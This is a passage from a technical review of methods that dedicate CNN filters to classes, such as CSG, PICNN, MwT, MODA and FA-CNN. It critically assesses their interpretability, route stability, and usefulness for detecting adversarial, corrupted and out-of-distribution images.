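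By the usual measures, MwT's modules can look better separated than MODA's even when they classify much less accurately. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, two MwT modules shared at most 3% of the network on average, compared with 14.6% for two MODA modules, but the classifiers assembled from MwT's modules were 4.6% accurate, while MODA's reached 78.7%. Low overlap means that two classes have different filters, but those filters may still be unable to compute a useful class score.

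The likely reason is that MwT, unlike MODA, uses gates that are lost when its modules are cut out, so each layer of the assembled classifier receives combinations of outputs that did not occur in training.

Qi and colleagues restore most of the accuracy with brief fine-tuning. This is a reasonable way to reuse a module, but it can't show that the module was a working route beforehand, because fine-tuning changes the weights. To test that, they would also need to fine-tune random sets of filters of the same size, but they compare the fine-tuned accuracy only with that of the full standard network.

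On 100 ImageNet classes, MODA's classifiers also stayed within a point of the standard network's accuracy, but a ResNet-18 module there contains 98% of the network, so a large drop in accuracy was unlikely. The CIFAR-100 result with VGG-16 is more informative because each module holds only 5.9% of the weights. Even so, the subsets had about 50 classes on average, and 50 merged modules may contain much of the network. Ngo and colleagues don't test whether the remaining filters can still recognise a class after its module is deleted, so they have evidence that MODA's modules are sufficient, but not that the network needs them.

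They also moved single modules between networks, replacing the score for one class in a weak LeNet-5, a very small network, with the score from a VGG-16 or ResNet-18 module. A small extra layer then learned to put all the scores on a common scale. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by 12.0 points on average, but by less than one point when they used CNNSplitter's replacement procedure with the same modules. The module's score contains useful information, but it isn't directly comparable with another network's scores.

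### What can a person learn from a "cat" filter?

If a filter is dedicated to cats, it should respond where the cat is. Liang and colleagues tested this with the ResNet-152 they had trained on six kinds of animal. They enlarged a filter's channel to the size of the image and compared the area of strong response with the animal's true location. The score is the Jaccard index, the shared area divided by the combined area.

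For cats, the score of a single filter's map rose from 0.38 with standard training to 0.47 with CSG. The score of a class activation map, which sums all the channels by their weight in the class score, rose less, from 0.37 to 0.40. Maps based on a filter's gradient rose from 0.26 to 0.29. Liang and colleagues report improvements for almost all the animals.

These scores are not high for this kind of image. Liang and colleagues cropped the photographs around individual animals, so if a cat fills half its crop, a map that marks the entire crop scores 0.5. CSG probably makes the filters respond less to the background, but the maps don't outline the animals accurately.

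Guo and colleagues made similar maps with Grad-CAM, a method that weights each channel by how much the class score would rise if the channel's values rose. In PICNN, a class's own filters highlighted regions such as a cat's body or a horse's head, while the other filters mostly highlighted meadow and road. In a standard network and in their rerun of CSG, the maps looked much the same for both sets of filters. They compared maps for selected photographs and did not score the maps.

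A more basic objection is that, even with an accurate map, we can learn the network's answer from a "cat" filter but not what in the image supports it. If the network mistakes a fox for a cat, its cat filters are active and the map covers the fox, but we can't tell from either whether the ears, the fur or the garden behind the animal caused the mistake. A filter for pointed ears would be more useful here, even though it would serve several classes.

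Guo and colleagues instead criticize filters for object parts, because someone still has to find out which part each filter detects, usually with another explanation method, whereas a class-specific filter comes with a class label. That is true, but the network's prediction already provides the class label.

### Filters for parts of objects

In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Zhu, in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each filter to respond to one part of one class, such as a cat's head. They needed no labels for the parts. Their method finds the position $\mu$ where a filter's channel is highest and assumes that the part is there. It then compares the channel with a template that has its peak at $\mu$:

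$$T_\mu(i,j) = \tau\,\max\Big(1 - 4\,\frac{|i-\mu_1| + |j-\mu_2|}{n},\; -1\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the width of the channel and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. On a channel 12 positions wide, the template equals $\tau$ at the peak, $0$ three steps away and $-\tau$ six or more steps away. A separate template $T^-$, for images of other classes, is $-\tau$ everywhere. The fit between a channel $x$ and a template $T$ is the sum of their products, $\sum_{ij} x_{ij}T_{ij}$.

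Suppose a filter outputs 5 at a cat's head and 4 at its tail, seven steps away. The fit is $5\tau - 4\tau = \tau$. If the filter outputs 0 at the tail instead, the fit rises to $5\tau$. On an image of a dog, any response makes the fit with $T^-$ negative, so the fit is highest when the filter outputs 0 everywhere.

The loss for each filter is the negative mutual information between its channels and the templates:

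$$L_f = -\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x\mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\,e^{\sum_{ij} x_{ij}T_{ij}}$$

where $Z_T$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice, this pushes a filter towards a single peak on images of its own class and towards silence on all others. Its class is simply the one whose images activate it most. Guo and colleagues describe the method as class-agnostic, which doesn't fit this loss.

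Zhang and colleagues used images of animals whose parts people had outlined, and checked whether a filter's strongest responses in each image overlapped a part by more than 0.2 on the same area measure. They scored each filter by how often it matched the part it matched most often. For VGG-16 with six kinds of animal, the average score rose from 0.72 to 0.90. This measure favours their method somewhat, because the network also multiplies each channel by its template, which removes responses far from the peak before the comparison.

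A second measure avoids that problem by using only the position of the peak. If a filter always detects the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the head should be similar in every image. The standard deviation of these distances, as a share of the image's diagonal, fell from 0.142 to 0.075.

Accuracy with six animals rose from 89.7% to 91.6%, though the modified network also had an extra convolutional layer. Accuracy fell when the network had to tell one kind of animal from everything else, for example from 98.7% to 95.4% on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn that accuracy may also fall with many classes because each class gets only a few filters. They did not test residual networks such as ResNet, where skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one channel.

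A person can learn more from these filters than from a plain "cat" filter, but perhaps less than the scores suggest. Most of them detect animals' heads, and Zhang and colleagues don't remove these filters to check how much the predictions depend on heads. Each part also belongs to only one class, so the network can't represent what cat heads and dog heads have in common.

Filters can represent clear parts without being dedicated to classes. Guo and colleagues tested a successor to this method that trains filters for image regions of any shape and doesn't assign the filters to classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above standard training, but its mutual information score was 0.067, compared with 0.191 for the standard network. By that score, its filters were more entangled than ordinary ones, although they were meant to be easier to interpret.

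### Splitting a mixed channel after training

Another option is to separate the concepts that a trained network's channels mix, without changing the network's behaviour. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 whose channel 1660, in the last convolutional layer, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

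The method first looks for channels that matter to two classes. A channel matters to a class if it contributes more than 3% of the class score in over 75% of the class's training images. But two breeds of dog may share a channel because they share a feature, in which case there is nothing to separate. Hesse and colleagues therefore examine which channels in the previous layer drive the channel's response for each class. They treat the channel as mixed if the two patterns of contributions have a cosine below 0.5, as was the case for clocks and cauliflowers (0.47).

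They then replace the channel with three copies. Suppose its output is $2a + 3b + c$, where $a$ is active mainly for clocks, $b$ mainly for cauliflowers and $c$ for both. The clock copy drops $b$ and computes $2a + c$. The cauliflower copy drops $a$ and computes $3b + c$. The third copy computes only $c$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

$$(2a + c) + (3b + c) - c = 2a + 3b + c$$

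which is the original output, so the network's predictions don't change. Across all the mixed channels that Hesse and colleagues found in this layer, the copy for the matching class carried 114% to 125% of the original activation on average, and the other copy between −9% and −21%.

Splitting a mixed channel into copies doesn't reduce accuracy, and it lets a person see two cleaner patterns instead of a confusing one. But the network immediately recombines the copies, so every later step still uses the mixed channel. The method also handles only two concepts at a time, needs class labels to find them, and uses several thresholds that Hesse and colleagues chose by hand.

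### Finding the right filters in an ordinary network

Chouman and colleagues' Manifestation Unit Protocol also leaves the network's filters unchanged. It stores a structured record for each filter, with its identifier, the classes it responds to, the filters that tend to be active with it, and settings for changing its activity. People can search these records in plain language. For the CIFAR-10 network, 96.8% of the top five search results were relevant, compared with 20.4% for a conventional search over the same statistics.

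To test whether the records identify useful filters, the researchers tried to steer the network from one class to another by multiplying the outputs of eight filters by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. The success rate was 6.7% with random filters and 58.9% with filters that were highly selective for the target. Restricting the choice to filters whose primary class was the target raised the rate to 76.3%.

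The restriction probably helps because a filter can score highly for cats and even more highly for dogs, so amplifying it would raise the dog score along with the cat score. Most of the remaining failures were between similar classes. However, multiplying an output by 30 or more pushes the network far outside its normal range, so a successful switch shows only what a filter can cause. The removal results are better evidence of what a filter does on an ordinary photograph.

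So a primary class can be a useful label for a filter even in a network with standard training, if it isn't treated as a full description. Chouman and colleagues acknowledge that it is inadequate for filters that mix several concepts. The label should work better in a network trained for dedicated filters, but they didn't test one.

### Keeping a channel's meaning from layer to layer

In most networks, channel 7 in one layer has nothing to do with channel 7 in the next. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a network, FA-CNN, in which each channel keeps its place and changes only gradually. Layer $L$ computes

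$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big)$$

where $F$ is the layer's ordinary computation and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, a layer can't overwrite what came before. If a value is 0.6 after layer 9 and layer 10 pushes against it as hard as possible, the result is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44. Apart from the effect of ReLU and pooling, each channel is a running average of what all the layers so far have contributed.

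At the end of the network, a fixed table assigns an equal share of the channels to each class (20 of 200 on CIFAR-10), and a class's score is the average of its channels. Every layer changes these same channels gradually by adding to them, so the assignment also applies to earlier layers. The routes are labelled but not separate, since $F$ can use one layer's dog channels to compute the next layer's cat channels.

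Farvardin and Chapman prove that averaging a class's final channels gives exactly its Grad-CAM map. In FA-CNN, Grad-CAM gives the same weight to all the class's own channels and zero weight to the others, so the map reduces to a plain average of the class's channels. One run of the network therefore produces maps for every class. Maps from earlier layers also show how the network arrives at its classification. On a photograph of a stork, the stork channels responded to the grass in early layers and concentrated on the bird from about layer 12.

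The equivalence also means that the maps are no more informative than Grad-CAM's. They show only evidence in favour of a class. FA-CNN divides each score by the total over all classes, so strong dog channels reduce the final cat score, but the cat map can't show this.

To test the maps, Farvardin and Chapman deleted pixels and tracked accuracy. They describe deleting the most important pixels, but their results make sense only if the least important went first. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, FA-CNN's maps did worse than those from two much slower methods, which cover parts of the image and measure the effect. At 40% to 60%, the methods performed similarly.

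The fixed table did not reduce accuracy with 100 classes. FA-CNN scored 77.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.8% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 75.1% and 77.0% for the same network with ordinary skip connections and an ordinary classifier. The best ResNets with a stronger training recipe reached 78.1% and 83.4%. This result is promising because other methods lose accuracy with many classes, but no removal test measures how far the network depends on each class's channels before the last layer.

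### How stable are the routes?

Images of the same class tend to use the same filters. MwT's average cohesion was 0.96, though standard networks also score highly. Qi and colleagues say it is hard to make the masks identical for all images of a class, so they leave rarely used filters out of the modules. Liang and colleagues provide better evidence. They clustered CIFAR-10 images by filter activity, without using the labels. In a network with fixed CSG gates, the cluster centres grouped the filters in nearly the same way as the gate matrix.

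PICNN's routes can also vary because its gates are random, so the network can use a filter for a photograph on one run and skip it for the same photograph on the next. This variation is small if training pushes the gates' probabilities close to 0 or 1, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often routes differ between runs on the same image.

The closest evidence on whether routes are stable across training runs comes from Liang and colleagues' 20 ResNet-20s, in which each class typically had about six filters to itself and about four were shared. But these counts could stay the same even if the routes changed. Cats might share a filter with dogs in one network and with deer in another, or a cat filter might detect ears in one and fur in the other. Ngo and colleagues trained each network three to five times, but they averaged accuracy, module size and overlap without comparing a class's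 modules between runs. In the study by Tangtartharakul and Storrs, the split between animals and inanimate objects reappeared in ten runs, but this result is about broad categories and whole experts, not individual classes and filters.

A fixed class table assigns cats to the same channels in every training run, but those channels may detect different features each time. To test this, one could match the filters of two networks by their responses to the same images, then check whether matching filters serve the same classes. None of the papers on CSG, PICNN, MwT or MODA does this.

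The papers don't measure how routes respond to small changes in an image either. MwT counts a gate as open at any value above zero, so slightly darkening a photograph could add or remove filters even if the prediction stays the same. In PICNN the predicted class sets the gates, so a small change to a borderline image could switch it to a completely different group of filters. Accuracy on corrupted images wouldn't reveal this, because a network can reach the same answer by another route. A direct test would compute the Jaccard index between the filters used for a photograph and those used for a slightly shifted or darkened copy. If the route is stable, this index should be clearly higher than the index between two different photographs of the same class.

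## Do dedicated filters make abnormal inputs easier to detect?

If images of a class normally take the same route through the network, an image that takes an unusual route may be abnormal. Liang and colleagues tested this idea with CSG. Deliberately altered images became slightly easier to detect, but the improvement was less than one percentage point in eight of nine comparisons. Experiments on class selectivity suggest that more selective filters make a network harder to fool on purpose, but no better, and sometimes worse, at classifying blurred or noisy photographs. Nobody seems to have compared dedicated filters with standard training for detecting images of things outside the network's classes.

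### Three kinds of abnormal input

An adversarial input is an image that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate which changes will raise its error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs.

A corrupted input is an image with ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or poor contrast. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training images and usually shows something outside the network's classes. For example, a photo of a house number is out-of-distribution for a network trained to classify only animals and vehicles.

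Detecting an abnormal input is different from being robust to it. A robust network still classifies an altered image of a cat as a cat, while a detector only has to flag the image as abnormal and can succeed even when the network's answer is wrong. Researchers often score detectors by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal image a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

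### When early and late layers disagree

Wang and colleagues, who use gates to find each image's route through an already trained network, also studied how adversarial changes affect that route. They altered a photograph of a tabby cat until VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel. In the early layers, the gates still resembled those for the original photograph, but in later layers they came to resemble the gates for car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat" instead, the routes were hard to tell apart, because the two kinds of cat share much of their route.

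Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the gates of normal ImageNet images from those of altered ones. With one to ten training images per class, the AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method that looked for inconsistent features. These results cover only attacks aimed at a randomly assigned wrong class. They left out attacks that could produce any wrong class because these usually end in a similar class, which makes their routes hard to distinguish.

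Fitting the gates is also slow. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) lists this as a limitation, along with the number of gates (15,104 for ResNet-50), which it says makes the detector generalise less well to other attacks. *Ptolemy* (2020) avoids fitting gates by finding the neurons that contribute most to each prediction, then merging these sets over all correctly classified images of a class to form that class's route. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the routes of different classes differed clearly. A detector can therefore compare an image's route with that of its predicted class without special training of the network.

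Li and colleagues trained their gates to encode the class and got higher scores than Wang and colleagues in all nine comparisons. With ten training images per class, the AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.953 for one type of classifier and from 0.915 to 0.928 for another. With five images per class, the second type improved only from 0.919 to 0.921.

This is weak evidence for training the routes. Li and colleagues probably copied the figures for the older method instead of rerunning it, because they are identical to the published ones. They also don't say which network they used or how strong their attack was. The two kinds of gate differ in other ways too, since Li and colleagues' gates are on or off and come from a single run of the network, while Wang and colleagues fit theirs separately for each image.

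### The CSG experiment

Liang and colleagues argue that class-specific filters should make disagreement between layers easier to see. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the network classifies it as a truck. The early layers still respond to fur. In a standard network, many late filters respond to both cats and trucks, so their activity doesn't clearly indicate either class. With dedicated filters, the truck filters are active and the cat filters are nearly silent, which clearly conflicts with the early layers' response to fur.

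To test this, they ran normal and altered CIFAR-10 images through a standard ResNet-20 and one trained with CSG. They averaged every channel after each convolutional layer and trained a random forest on these averages to tell the two kinds of image apart. (A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular channel's average is above 0.4.)

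They used three white-box attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. PGD does this repeatedly in smaller steps. CW searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong answer. The settings are in Liang, Ouyang and colleagues' *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The table shows the detector's error rate, averaged over five repeats:

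| Attack | Network | 500 training images per class | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Standard | 4.76% | 4.60% | 4.15% |
| FGSM | CSG | 4.50% | 3.94% | 3.84% |
| PGD | Standard | 5.03% | 6.20% | 4.08% |
| PGD | CSG | 4.52% | 3.95% | 3.25% |
| CW | Standard | 7.33% | 6.76% | 6.46% |
| CW | CSG | 7.03% | 6.18% | 5.87% |

CSG did better in all nine comparisons, but the gains are small. There were 100 test images per class. If each appeared once normally and once altered, the test had 2,000 inputs, and the 0.31-point gain on FGSM with the most training data is about six inputs. In the standard network, the error on PGD rose from 5.03% to 6.20% when the training set doubled. More data shouldn't make the detector worse, so chance alone can apparently move these averages by about a point. Liang and colleagues don't report the spread between repeats or say whether they retrained the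 networks each time. If they didn't, all nine comparisons could reflect a single pair of networks in which CSG happened to do better.

It is also unclear whether the detector uses the disagreement between layers. A typical ResNet-20 has 688 channel averages, and only 64 come from the layer that CSG gates. The random forest could do well by detecting the added noise in the early layers, which would explain why it was already about 95% accurate on the standard network. Repeating the test with harmless random noise of the same strength would show whether this is happening.

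Even if the forest uses the disagreement, dedicated filters may not be necessary. A standard network's late layers also identify the wrong class clearly, but only after the classifier has combined all 64 channels. Decision trees are bad at such combinations because they split on one number at a time, so a single filter that indicates "truck" is much easier for them to use. Giving the forest the network's predicted class as an extra input, which Liang and colleagues didn't try, might therefore remove most of CSG's advantage.

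### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

The detector's training images came from the same attacks as its test images, which makes the defender's task easier. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, give an idea of how much this can matter. They use networks with standard training, and each of their routes contains one neuron or channel per layer. The method starts with a random route and repeatedly swaps one neuron, keeping the swap if the new route catches more abnormal examples. It then learns what values each class normally produces along the route. The final detector combines the votes of 21 such routes.

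Zhao and colleagues selected routes using examples from either five attacks or FGSM alone, and set the detector to raise false alarms on 5% of normal images. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the routes selected with FGSM alone detected every FGSM image and 93% of PGD images, but only 31% of CW images. The routes selected with all five attacks, which included CW, detected 85% of CW images. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the FGSM routes generalise well. This is not a fair conclusion for the ResNet-44, but it is for their VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the FGSM routes detected 83% of CW images and the five-attack routes detected 95%.

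A harder test would use an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for a change that fools both it and the classifier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, after whom the CW attack is named, reported bypassing ten detection methods. The attacks in Liang and colleagues' experiment try to fool only the classifier, so the error rates above are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an informed attacker.

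### How many alarms would be real?

The test used as many altered images as normal ones, but altered images are probably rare in practice. If one in 1,000 images is altered, a system that receives 100,000 images will see 100 altered ones and 99,900 normal ones. At the lowest error rate in the table, 3.25%, a detector that is wrong equally often on both kinds would catch about 97 of the altered images but raise false alarms on about 3,247 normal ones. Only about 3% of its alarms (97 of 3,344) would be for altered images.

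With the standard network's error of 4.08%, the share of alarms that are real would be 2.3%, so CSG's improvement hardly changes how useful an alarm is. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise false alarms on only about 0.1% of normal images. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would miss more of the altered images, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many.

### The black-box attacks

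The appendix also reports an effect on robustness, which is much larger than the effect on detection. Liang and colleagues tried two black-box attacks, which use the network's predicted probabilities to search for a change that misleads it. An attack that changes a single pixel fooled the standard network 14% of the time and the CSG network 2% of the time. A local search attack fooled them 15% and 2% of the time, respectively.

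All four rates are whole percentages, so there may have been only 100 attacked images. Even so, a drop from 14% to 2% is unlikely to be chance. However, these networks' accuracy without an attack is three to four points below the main results for unexplained reasons, so it is hard to know what else differed.

A failed search also doesn't prove that a network is robust. If CSG makes the network very confident, small changes will barely move the predicted probabilities, and the search will have little to guide it even if a misleading image is close by. Liang and colleagues offer a different guess, that CSG increases the distance between images of the same class and reduces the distance between classes. This would make the classes harder to separate, so they presumably meant the reverse. They say the explanation needs to be verified.

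### Selectivity, attacks and corruption

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) provide better evidence on robustness in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They trained networks with their reward or penalty for class selectivity, whose strength is $\alpha$, and tested them on adversarial images and on corrupted ones. They trained 20 networks at each setting for ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, and five for ResNet-50.

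Networks trained to have lower class selectivity generally classified corrupted images more accurately. ResNet-18 with standard training classified 13.5% of corrupted Tiny ImageNet images correctly, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -2$ raised accuracy to 17%. The penalty improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of corruption for ResNet-18, 14 of 15 for ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

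Raising selectivity had little effect on ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images until $\alpha$ reached 1, after which accuracy fell. The harm was greater in ResNet-20. Some of this reflects lower overall accuracy, since rewarding selectivity also reduces accuracy on clean images. When Leavitt and Morcos divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, the benefit of low selectivity remained, but the harm from high selectivity in ResNet-18 disappeared. They suspect that those networks were already too inaccurate for the comparison to be informative. The evidence that reducing selectivity helps on corrupted images is therefore stronger than the evidence that increasing it hurts.

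White-box attacks had the opposite effect. With very small changes, the less selective networks stayed ahead because they were more accurate to begin with. As FGSM and PGD made larger changes, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also made altered images with standard networks and tested the other networks on them. The more selective networks still did better when the changes were strong, so their advantage can't come entirely from hiding the information an attacker needs to calculate a good change. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

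Training on abnormal images can also change how selective a network is. Training on PGD images made networks more selective, while AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image distortions, made them less so.

### Why would selectivity have opposite effects?

Leavitt and Morcos's explanation involves dimensionality, the number of independent ways a layer's activity varies across images. Suppose a layer's two filters output (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) on three images. The second output is always twice the first, so the layer's activity has only one dimension. If the outputs were (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 6), the activity would have two dimensions. For a real layer, Leavitt and Morcos count how many dimensions they need to account for 95% of the variation, and divide by the total number available.

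Activity in more selective networks had lower dimensionality in about the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and throughout ResNet-20. Leavitt and Morcos then subtracted each layer's activity on the clean images from its activity on the altered ones and measured the dimensionality of the difference. These differences spread over more dimensions in less selective networks. In early layers, the differences caused by adversarial changes spread over many more dimensions than those caused by corruption.

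Leavitt and Morcos also measured how strongly each filter reacts to small changes in the image. In less selective networks, the filters reacted more consistently from one image to the next, so an attacker can change many filters' responses at once. In more selective networks, a filter might react strongly on some images and hardly at all on others, and the final output changed less when the image changed slightly. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity gives an attacker more to exploit.

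This explanation accounts for the attacks better than for the corruption. Corruption also spreads over more dimensions in less selective networks, yet those networks handle it better. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that corruption mostly misses the dimensions that matter for classification, while attacks target them. That is plausible, but they infer it from the size of the changes and don't measure which dimensions the classifier uses. They also don't vary dimensionality while holding selectivity fixed.

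Leavitt and Morcos's results may not carry over to CSG, because their selectivity reward acts on every convolutional layer, while CSG gates only the last. The results are consistent with the lower success rate of black-box attacks on CSG. They give more reason to worry about corrupted images, but Liang and colleagues don't report CSG's accuracy on those.

The two studies may also differ on detection. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the jump in dimensionality could help identify adversarial images, although they note that earlier evidence is conflicting. The changes spread over fewer dimensions in more selective networks, so dedicated filters could make an attack less effective but also leave less evidence of it in the early layers.

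### Images from outside the training classes

Recent detectors for out-of-distribution images also use channel activity, but in networks with standard training. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) record the range of values that each channel produces on the training images of a class, using the channel's lowest and highest values and the share of positions where it is active. The score for a new image is the number of values outside the ranges for its predicted class.

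For example, suppose that on images of planes, the highest values of three channels range from 4 to 9, 0 to 1 and 2 to 6. A new image that the network classifies as a plane gives 5, 3 and 1. The second and third values are out of range, so the image scores 2. The full method first rescales the values, splits each class into clusters of similar images and uses the cluster with the lowest count. Dedicated filters might help because ship filters would have narrow ranges close to zero on planes, so any unusual activity would stand out.

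Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, take an existing score that is high when the class scores $s_c$ are high, and multiply it by a sum over the channels:

$$S = \Big(\sum_k \min(m_k,\, t)\Big)\,\log\sum_c e^{s_c}$$

Here $m_k$ is the highest value in channel $k$, and the cap $t$ stops a few extreme channels from dominating the sum. If the highest values are 5, 1 and 0 and the cap is 2, the sum is 3. Normal images should get higher scores than out-of-distribution ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly accepted 35.5% of out-of-distribution images using the original score, and 16.6% with the channel values included. The method gained little when the out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-100, which look much like CIFAR-10 images. Hassan and Ngo also worked on MODA, so they had a way to train dedicated filters, but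 they tested Catalyst on standard networks.

Zhao and colleagues also used their routes to detect abnormal inputs. They selected routes using images from Tiny ImageNet, then tested them on images of house numbers, which they had not used in the selection. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the routes detected about 91% of the house numbers in both CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 98% to 99% of the Tiny ImageNet images. So routes can detect unfamiliar images in an ordinary network, at least when the images look very different from the training data.

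None of these recent studies compares dedicated filters with standard training, and it would be risky to guess the result from classification accuracy. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their ImageNet training. Detection tended to improve as accuracy rose to about 76%, the standard network's level, and got slightly worse above that. The best detector also depended on the training method. The methods included data augmentation and adversarial training, but none dedicated filters to classes. A CSG network that matches standard accuracy could therefore still be better or worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

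In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) split a network's last-layer activity into a part that strongly affects the class scores and a part that hardly affects them. For example, if two filters have identical weights to each class, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves all the scores unchanged, but a detector can still flag the combination as unusual. They found that the part with little effect on the scores was better than the full activity for detecting images very different from the training data. For images closer to the training data, some detectors worked better using only the part that strongly affects the scores.

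Training every filter to serve a class could remove some of the information that helps detect images very different from the training images, while making less obviously abnormal images easier to detect. But an unfamiliar animal that looks like a cat, such as a fox, may activate the cat filters just as a cat would. Its route would then look normal, even if the network clearly separates the classes it was trained on.
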